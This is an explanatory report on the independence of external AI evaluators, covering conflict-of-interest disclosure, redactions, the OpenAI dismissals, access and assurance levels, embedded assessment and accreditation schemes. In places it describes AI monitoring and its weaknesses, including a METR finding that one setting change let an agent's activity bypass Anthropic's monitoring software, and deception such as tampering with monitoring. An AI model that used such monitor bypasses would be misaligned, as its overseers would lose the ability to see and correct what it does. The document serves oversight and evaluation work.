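The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer while they are testers. A tester who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract there or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

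He found examples in published work. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a May 2026 METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist did not show his recent job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

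Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist is fair, but it is a little too harsh on the standard itself. AEF-1's general clause on potential conflicts is broad enough to include a job offer, and he learned of the Anthropic job talks from METR's disclosures. However, two testers with the same tie could both fill in the checklist honestly and leave readers with different impressions, because one volunteered the information and the other only answered the questions. The scientific journal PNAS avoids this by asking authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could do the same and add a question about current job talks.

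AEF-1 also does not explicitly ban control by a competitor. OpenAI could control a tester that evaluates Anthropic without breaking the clause on developer control, though the tester would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a company that makes a competing drug or device may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

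When a rule makes shareholders step aside, it matters whose shares count. AEF-1 addresses direct holdings by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and sets up a testing organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the developer, and the sister offers her brother a job at the developer during the evaluation. AEF-1's checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of these ties. The standard also doesn't require testers to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

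### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio has published the practices it follows in every assessment, arranged under AEF-1's headings. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. It discloses which versions it received. If its access was too limited to judge some risk, it has to mention that in its public report. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied.

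SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the gap materially affects the conclusion. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind.

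SecureBio protects its test questions in several ways, because a developer that knows the questions could train a model to answer them. It keeps a private set of tasks, called a holdout set, that it shares with nobody. If a model scored 80% on the tasks that others have seen but only 55% on equally hard private ones, the gap would suggest that the first group was in its training data and that 55% is the better estimate of its ability. SecureBio also puts canary strings into its tests. These are unusual sequences of characters that a model would be very unlikely to reproduce unless its training data had included the test. Developers receive summary scores without the answers, which makes it harder for them to train a model on particular tasks.

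Readers still have to trust SecureBio's decisions about what to publish and the developer's claims about what is confidential. SecureBio publishes its own report where it judges public disclosure appropriate, so a reader who finds no report can't tell whether SecureBio withheld it or never tested the model. A public list of completed assessments, with a reason for each missing report, would settle that. The developer initially decides what counts as confidential, and an outsider can't easily dispute a company's claim about its own trade secrets.

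### Corrections, redactions and editorial control

A developer needs some chance to comment, because testers make mistakes and may not realise which details are sensitive. An opinion article in Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, argued that correcting facts is not editorial control, but that a dispute over wording shouldn't bury a finding. The distinction is workable if the report treats each kind of request differently:

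| The developer wants to | Example | Who should decide | What readers should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | The report names the wrong version of the model | The tester, after checking the developer's evidence | The corrected text |
| Remove a confidential or dangerous detail | The report includes a customer's data or a working attack | The tester, or an outside reviewer if the two disagree | A marked gap, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusion |
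| Change or block a finding | The developer wants "failed" to become "needs further study" | The tester alone | The tester's finding, with the developer's reply |

The signatories of the September letter accept redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want a time limit on redaction, so that a developer can't delay a report indefinitely by repeatedly requesting cuts.

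Suggestions about style are harder to classify. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They were free to refuse, so OpenAI did not have editorial control, but emphasis affects what busy readers remember. Publishing the developer's comments alongside the report would let readers judge how much those comments changed it.

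A developer may call an unflattering finding a trade secret. Suppose a tester plants 100 violations, the developer's monitoring software misses 40 of them, and the developer objects to publication because the software is secret. The tester should publish the failure rate, because it would not help a rival copy the software, but leave out the software's design, which may well be a trade secret.

Sometimes a finding can't be published without revealing a company's secret. For example, competitors would like to know how much AI has sped up a company's own research. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment raised this problem. Readers knew that evidence was missing but couldn't check whether Anthropic needed to remove it. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the public body that approves testers, so that at least one outsider has the complete evidence. They would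 also bar companies from using confidentiality to suppress material findings.

Suppose a new model solves 87 of 100 hacking tasks and its predecessor solved 83. The tester writes that the new model is more dangerous, and the developer replies that the difference is chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), uses the same two scores to explain confidence intervals, which show how much a result might vary with a different set of similar questions. For a score of 83 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The new score lies inside that range, so the developer's objection is reasonable, and the tester should report the interval.

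The tester might still have good reason for concern, for example because a new model solved the hardest tasks without hints. The developer should then be able to publish a reply but not to change the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel of other qualified testers examine serious technical disputes, and that anything still unresolved stay visible in the record. A plan made before the test also helps. If it had defined a meaningful increase as ten points, neither side could change the threshold after seeing the scores.

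If a tester discovers a way of wording requests that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer is right to want the wording kept secret, and a responsible tester would agree. The Canadian guidance separates three audiences. The developer may need the full details to fix the problem, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public gets a general description that attackers can't use.

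The public version could still disclose that the safeguards failed, how seriously, and roughly how much effort it took to defeat them. If even that would attract attackers, a short delay with a set end date is reasonable while the developer fixes the model. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish, because it benefits from silence. SecureBio makes this judgment using a list of hazardous material, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both.

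### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly accepted that outside evaluators should control their own findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them added that Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

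Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. A right of approval is editorial control, even if Anthropic never uses it to block a finding. Anthropic has some reason for caution, because a new evaluator may not recognise a trade secret, but a right to request redactions would address that. New evaluators also have the least reputation to rely on in a dispute with the developer, so they need editorial freedom at least as much as established ones.

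OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That is close to SecureBio's policy, except that OpenAI makes the redactions. Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on how "confidential" is defined. If it covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the consent requirement amounts to a veto over publishing those findings.

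The companies worried that embedded evaluators might pass secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such a ban would be a modest restriction if it applied to individuals, but a serious one if it applied to whole organisations, because the field is so small. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it has not been subject to an organisation-wide ban. Constant observation seems more harmful, because employees are unlikely to speak frankly about a safety problem while a colleague is watching.

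### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to explain the records, and OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang raised doubts about whether employees can do so safely. All three worked on AI safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

Korbak wrote in a post, quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI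 told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied having shared any. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI rejected this explanation. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a 9 October statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep working with outside assessors.

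Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Their accounts may overlap, since an employee whose job is to brief investigators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the rule is vague. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since OpenAI signed its agreement with METR more than a month after the dismissals.

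The effect on other employees may last longer. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Such fear could weaken an evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know what the rules allow will probably say less than they could.

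The September letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff, but its clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator should extend that protection to employees who answer the evaluator's questions in good faith. It should also list what employees may share and name someone who can quickly answer their questions about it. A developer could still dismiss an employee who leaked secrets, but it would have to identify the rule the employee broke.

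## Access to unreleased models, and the dependence it creates

A tester with full control over a report can still describe only what the developer let them see. Testers need extensive access to reach a sound conclusion about an unreleased model, and for now developers mostly grant it voluntarily. This gives testers a reason not to offend the developer, even if they take no money and nobody edits their findings.

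### What testers need to see

Testers need a model close to the one the public will get, because a developer may go on training an early version or give it new tools. But if testers wait for the final version, they may have only days before its release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar the two models must be.

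They also asked for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester can't tell whether it is able to. The institute wanted to switch safety filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

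Documents and interviews matter most when a test covers the company as well as the model. Incident logs record which problems a monitoring system caught, and the engineers who run it may know what it tends to miss. A tester who has both the logs and interviews with the engineers can check one against the other.

Short testing periods limit what testers can do with their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute estimates that a few days are enough for automated tests, but that full expert red-teaming and trials with human volunteers can take several weeks. It also warned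 against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, so a tester with less than a week may have little time to gather the evidence needed for them.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sorted access into three levels. Black-box access lets testers ask the model questions and read its replies. Grey-box access also lets them see part of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets them see and change its internal calculations.

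| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | The model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, the probability of each word, and the safety filters' responses | Also the methods behind the developer's internal tests | At least 20 business days |
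| AL3 | White-box: also the internal calculations and full access to the safety filters | Also complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Word probabilities are useful because some dangerous answers are rare. If a model gives such an answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can estimate how likely the answer is from far fewer attempts.

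AL1 and AL2 are feasible now. Charnock and colleagues called AL2 "clearly within reach", and developers had offered its main parts by January 2026, though not necessarily to the same tester. AL3 was still experimental because no outside tester had tried white-box methods on a closed model. On open models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed.

Developers fail to meet the time requirement more often than any other. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, far less than even AL1 requires. Deeper access seldom makes up for a short testing period, because testers usually need more time to use it.

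### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what an auditor could still miss, so that readers know how far they can trust an audit. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system and some documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
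| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
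| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

A low-level audit can be accurate but misleading if it covers only a company's public chatbot. The chatbot may have strong safeguards while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The audit would miss the greater danger from that internal model, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole.

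AAL-2 now looks feasible when the developer is willing. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has some features of AAL-3, since METR's six employees have continuing access and Anthropic doesn't pay them. But an AAL-3 auditor could also examine customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, all of which Reuters reported remain off limits to METR.

A lack of access and qualified staff limits external testing much more than a lack of money does. If six developers each released six models a year and paid $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit of each model, the total would be $21.6 million. That is more than METR received in contributions in 2024, but it's a small expense for companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars.

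### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum set out developers' reasons for caution in its 2025 report. It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. Training data needs particular protection, and so do model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

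The security argument is serious. Criminals would want a tester's access to a helpful-only model, and an attacker used METR's stolen access key for three weeks before METR stopped it. Trade secrets are also a real concern. Word probabilities can help a skilled tester work out a model's size and part of its design, and someone who tests several companies' models could unintentionally carry ideas between them.

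These are good reasons to control how testers work, but weaker reasons to withhold what they need. Testers can use many grey-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's computers in its offices. The minimum-information rule also works only if someone knows in advance what an investigation will require. METR's investigators at OpenAI found gaps in their data only after they had started, and needed a fuller set to fill them.

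The Frontier Model Forum says developers engage assessors when a test is most likely to give a meaningful result. Findings about an unfinished model may be out of date by its release, but early testing can reveal behaviour that later training hides, and the tester can repeat the most important tests on the final version. If the developer alone chooses the test date, it can leave too little time for anyone to act on bad results.

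The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that a sufficiently independent team inside the company could do some of the open-ended testing. Such a team would have excellent access and pose little added security risk, but its members would depend on the developer for their salaries as well as their access.

### How deep access can weaken independence

Researchers and evaluators worry that developers can influence reviews by controlling access to sensitive information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Set out in full, the argument is:

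1. Deeper access makes a test better.
2. Only the developer can grant it.
3. The developer can take it away from a tester whose findings it dislikes.
4. The tester wants to keep it.
5. So the access that improves the test also gives the tester more to lose by reporting bad news.

Someone who tests only released models has little to fear from losing the developer's favour, because they can often do the work as an ordinary customer. An embedded tester who lost access would lose research that nobody outside the company could repeat. Deeper access therefore raises V, the value of staying in the developer's favour, in the earlier model of when a tester gains from leniency.

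Testers can feel this pressure without being threatened. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that researchers who rely on the industry's computers and models face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. METR's admission that such worries affected its judgement calls at OpenAI fits this account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs. METR's embedded team takes no fee, but its daily work depends heavily on Anthropic's premises and systems.

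The first premise is well supported. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity bypassed monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Denying testers this kind of access would protect their independence, but they would miss flaws like this one.

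**A legal right of access** would make the second premise false. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the plant's owner can't remove them for writing a critical report. A law that only requires developers to hire an auditor every year, as Illinois's SB 315 does, is much weaker, because a developer can hire a different auditor next time.

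A contract can weaken the third premise without new legislation by fixing the tester's access for a set period and limiting the grounds for ending it to things like a security breach. If a tester with a one-year contract published a damaging finding in the third month, it would keep its access for nine more months, but it would still have to think about renewal. A single non-renewable term of two or three years would remove that worry, but it would also mean losing an experienced tester when the term ended.

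A developer can also punish a tester without formally ending access, by answering questions slowly or refusing one data set after another. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over access. The mediator would have to work quickly, because a ten-day dispute would use up half of a 20-day test, and the developer would gain from the delay even if it lost. The contract should therefore extend the test by the length of any dispute that the tester wins.

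Access can work as a reward as well as a threat. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards, a prospect that could influence the review. Anthropic may reasonably want to see how a new partner handles secrets first, but it should publish the conditions for moving up a tier, and these should depend on the evaluator's security and accuracy, not on its conclusions.

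**Reports that state what the developer withheld** make refusing access less attractive to the developer. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer won't supply a helpful-only model, the tester shouldn't assume that the model is dangerous, but shouldn't write "we found no dangerous abilities" either. The tester could accurately conclude that the public version refused the requests and that nobody outside the company knows what the model could do without its safeguards.

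**Using several testers at once** can help even if each wants to keep its access. If each tester had a 60% chance of reporting a serious flaw, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of two independent testers reported it. The gain would be smaller if both feared losing access to the same developer's models, because both might then stay silent. The testers also have to test the same things, but developers now tend to divide the work by subject, which leaves no second opinion to compare. Having several testers can also give the developer more leverage, since it can drop one more easily, so this remedy works best alongside fixed contracts.

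The argument is strongest where access is informal and the public knows little about it. A developer that has announced its evaluators would have to explain why it removed one. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident, so a tester doesn't always lose access after an unwelcome report. But a tester can't know in advance whether it will keep its access, and the fear of losing it can affect a report even if the developer would never have withdrawn it.

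### Embedded assessment

Embedded assessors have the most to gain or lose from deep access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers start hosting them now. The evidence that embedding works comes from short trials. METR's three weeks at Anthropic produced useful findings, and Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days and couldn't question the model involved in the attack.

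The paper would have the two sides agree on four matters before work begins:

- **Access.** Assessors get the same access as the employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. The developer grants requests for more unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it tells the assessor.
- **Security.** Assessors use the developer's computers and sign confidentiality agreements. The agreement can also require background checks, log their activity and restrict copies outside the building.
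- **Independence.** Assessors control their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the findings.
- **Legal protection.** The developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. Assessors keep any legal right to act as whistleblowers.

Some security conditions can harm the test. The UK institute wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, since the logs would reveal its questions. For embedded assessors, however, activity logs are one of the main protections against theft or misuse. As a possible compromise, a security team with no role in building or testing the model could hold the logs and open them only when it suspects a breach. The same team could check assessors' notes for secrets without showing the notes to the people under review.

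*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also mentions an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings become public, in which case the public might learn only that an assessment had taken place. The paper presents the clause as a way to attract reluctant developers, but it would also let them block the release of any unfavorable findings. It might be tolerable in a first trial, as long as nobody cites the trial as evidence of safety.

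The paper favors continuous assessment over occasional visits, partly because a company that controls the timing may invite assessors when it expects good results. OpenAI's November agreements with outside testers are a more limited start. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed them but argued that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The main objection to a continuous presence is that assessors may come to share the developer's outlook. Assessors who spend every day with the engineers learn how hard their problems are. After a year, a gap in monitoring that would have alarmed a newcomer may seem like a normal limitation that everyone is working on. This can happen without anyone lying or granting a favour, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal it.

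Rotation is the usual remedy, but it requires many people. If METR's six embedded employees each served for one year, METR would need 18 people over three years to keep the team at full strength at a single developer. That is more than a third of its full-time staff, who number fewer than 50.

The paper's alternative is for colleagues who don't work at the developer to review the findings periodically. This needs fewer people, and someone who has never met the engineers is more likely to question an excuse that the embedded team has come to accept. But the reviewer has to see the evidence, so the agreement must allow at least one outside colleague to read it on the premises. The draft report alone would not be enough, because the embedded team would already have decided what to leave out.

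It's too early to know how serious this problem will be in AI, because METR's continuing arrangement at Anthropic began only in October 2026. Familiarity also has benefits, since employees may speak more openly to someone they know. Outside review from the start would at least provide a comparison if the embedded team's judgements became more lenient.

### Government testers

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute don't depend on developers' fees, and they can use secret intelligence about how terrorists or hostile states might misuse a model, which a non-profit would rarely see. This makes them valuable partners for developers but doesn't guarantee them access. The UK institute, like Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

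Governments have sometimes had deeper access in other respects. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores assigned by the safety filters. One likely reason is that government institutes can offer stronger security. The UK institute restricts information to named groups of staff and uses code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model.

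Most of the argument that access creates dependence still applies to a government institute that relies on voluntary cooperation. Its testers want to see the next model, and a developer could invite them later or give them less information. Losing access would not close the institute but would make it much less useful to ministers. But a government can propose a law if companies stop cooperating, which gives its testers some bargaining power that METR lacks.

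Government testers may also have to consider their own government's interests. Ministers might want a developer to build a data centre in their country, or might already use its models. Testers could then face pressure over an unwelcome report even if the developer pays them nothing. Fixed terms for the testing institute's director and a published rule on when reports come out would offer some protection.

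Governments also depend on one another. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record doesn't show Kenya running any models, though it may have been able to. A government that only supplies test questions has to rely on another government's account of the results.

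## How testing organisations are accredited and publicly listed

Anyone who assigns testers or relies on their reports needs to know which ones are competent and impartial. Testers can't establish this themselves because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, an IVO cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, methods or status. Many older industries use accreditation to establish it and publish lists of the accredited organisations.

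### The chain of trust

Suppose a toy maker wants to prove that its paint contains no lead. It sends samples to a laboratory, and a shop abroad that has never heard of the laboratory accepts the report. The shop is relying on a chain with four links:

1. **A standard.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 17025, which sets out what a competent testing laboratory must do.
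2. **A body that applies it.** The laboratory trains its staff, maintains its equipment and tests the paint as the standard requires.
3. **An accreditor.** A national body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia, inspects the laboratory, watches its staff at work and publishes a list of the tests it can do competently.
4. **Peer review.** Accreditors follow a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and experts from other countries' accreditors visit every few years to check that they do.

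Peer review avoids an endless series of checkers, each checking the one before. However, reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will later review them.

Laboratories pay their accreditors, so accreditors that competed for customers could become lenient, as the credit rating agencies did. EU law prevents this by allowing each country only one national accreditor and forbidding accreditors to compete with one another. The United States has several, so an American scheme for AI testers would do better to name one than to let testers choose.

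Nobody in the accreditation chain repeats the laboratory's paint test. A UKAS certificate demonstrates "technical competence for a defined scope", meaning that the laboratory can do certain tests properly, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular report is correct.

Several ISO standards could apply to AI testers, depending on the work:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Possible use in AI testing |
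|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that test things by a defined method | Running a fixed set of hacking tasks and scoring the results |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine something and often use professional judgement | Judging whether a developer's safeguards meet a requirement |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | Examining individual red-teamers |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Checking a developer's procedures for managing risk |

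ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these standards written for AI, but its name could mislead buyers. It covers certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The auditors check whether a company has made someone responsible for each risk, keeps records and acts on problems. They don't attack the model, and they could qualify without ever having tried to break one. A developer could therefore pass the audit with perfect records of a weak red-team test.

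The standard addresses a real problem. When the British Standards Institution (BSI) published it in July 2025, City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reported that hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, and that AI developers supplied many of these services. A BSI director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification, so it would gain if buyers insisted on accredited certifiers.

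### Degrees of independence under ISO/IEC 17020

ISO/IEC 17020 has the most detailed rules on independence. ISO published a new edition in March 2026, and inspection bodies have until March 2029 to adopt it, according to INAB, the Irish accreditor. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) sets out the new clauses beside the old ones.

Every inspection body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships. It must remove or reduce each threat and be able to show how. It may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results, which would rule out contingent fees. The new edition also requires bodies that use AI in their inspections to ensure that the AI is suitable for the job. This rule would have covered METR's use of AI analysts at OpenAI.

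The old edition had three types of inspection body. Type A was fully independent, Type B inspected only for its own parent organisation, and Type C served outside clients but also had a hand in designing, making or selling the kind of thing it inspected. The new edition has only two:

- **Type A** bodies and their staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item they inspect, or similar competing items. They may not belong to a company that does. Nor may such a company be able to influence their findings through shared owners, directors, managers or contracts.
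- **Type non-A** bodies may have these ties but must separate inspection from their other work. The same person may not both design and inspect an item, unless the rules of the particular scheme allow it and the results don't suffer.

Accenture supplies Claude to its clients, so under ISO/IEC 17020 it could not be a Type A inspector of Claude or of competing models such as OpenAI's. It might still qualify as Type non-A if it kept its evaluators separate from its sales staff, and so might a developer's own safety team. A public list that showed only "accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" would therefore not distinguish a developer's employees from a fully independent tester. The list has to show the type for each kind of work, because the standard lets one organisation be Type A for some inspections and non-A for others.

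The Type A conditions fit AI testing badly in two respects. First, they ban inspectors from using the item they inspect. Read literally, this would exclude almost everyone in the field, since testers write code and analyse data with the same companies' models. An AI scheme would need a narrower ban, perhaps on building products that depend on the model. Second, the conditions are too weak on fees. They let the client choose and pay the inspector, and they set no limit on how much of the inspector's income may come from one client. A tester that earned 90% of its income from one developer would have to manage the threat to its impartiality under the general rules, but it would not be automatically disqualified.

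The confidentiality clause also limits what testers can publish. An inspection body must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public and keep everything else confidential unless the client agrees otherwise.

### Three lists of security testers

The closest existing trade to red-teaming AI is penetration testing, in which companies hire outsiders to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. Buyers in Britain and many other countries can find testers through CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, which has more than 500 members according to its *Our Mission*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a stricter scheme, CHECK, mainly for testing government systems. In the United States, FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, recognises the assessors who examine them.

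| | CREST | CHECK | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Companies that pass an assessment of their procedures, staff, testing methods and data security | Companies with a current security certificate, whose testers hold a professional title and government security clearance | Assessors that the accreditor A2LA has checked against ISO/IEC 17020 and FedRAMP's own requirements |
| What the public sees | A searchable directory of members by service, scheme and country | A list of approved companies | A list of assessors and the cloud services they have assessed |
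| How status lapses | Failure to renew each year, or suspension or removal for a breach | The company stops meeting the standard or stops doing CHECK tests regularly | The assessor loses its accreditation, or FedRAMP withdraws recognition over poor work |
| Who handles complaints | CREST, if the complaint comes from a client or potential client | The company first; the NCSC oversees the quality of its reports | FedRAMP for poor assessments, A2LA for breaches of the standard |

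CREST's directory is partly a sales tool. Members write their own profiles, and buyers can send them enquiries directly. CREST's *About Membership* advertises the hundreds of sales leads that members have received this way. CREST also loses fee income when it expels a member.

CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires companies to act with objectivity and independence, to declare any personal gain from proposed work and to disclose any interest in products they recommend. It also requires them to always act in the client's best interests, and to keep results confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or a law, regulator or scheme owner requires it. These last two rules make sense when a bank orders a test of its own network, because the bank loses most if the tester is careless. When the client is an AI developer, the people at risk may not be parties to the contract. A CREST member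 that wanted to publish findings as SecureBio does would need the developer's consent, preferably in writing before the test.

Members also may not publish anything "derogatory to CREST or to the dignity of the industry". A tester who publicly criticised a rival's weak report could face a complaint under this clause. AI testers need to be free to criticise one another because the field's methods are still unsettled.

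Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), a client who can't resolve a dispute with a member company can complain to CREST, which replies within three working days and aims to deal with most cases within eight weeks. CREST's head of governance investigates, and the chief executive oversees the case. The company can respond to the initial findings before it and CREST agree on corrective action. A company that faces suspension or removal can appeal to CREST's International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal.

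This process gives the accused company a fair hearing, but an academic who spotted a serious error in a member's published report could not use it, nor could a person harmed by a badly tested product. The findings stay confidential, though CREST may tell relevant third parties about a serious sanction. An expelled company disappears from the directory, and someone who looks it up later can't tell whether it was dishonest or just stopped paying. Some registers of individual professionals publish much more about past misconduct.

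CHECK has better rules about the terms of a test. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the tester and customer to agree on a realistic amount of time for a thorough test. If the customer insists on a test the tester considers inappropriate, the report must record the tester's advice and the customer's decision. It must also list any restrictions the customer imposed. A CHECK company would have had to record a restriction such as the short time SecureBio had with Astra, which SecureBio disclosed voluntarily.

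The contract must also allow the testing company to give the NCSC a copy of its report. The customer still picks and pays the tester, but the tester knows that a government expert may read the report and notice careless or lenient work. CHECK also requires testers to propose a solution for every weakness they find. That rule would suit AI less well, because testers who came back to test the repair would be reviewing their own advice.

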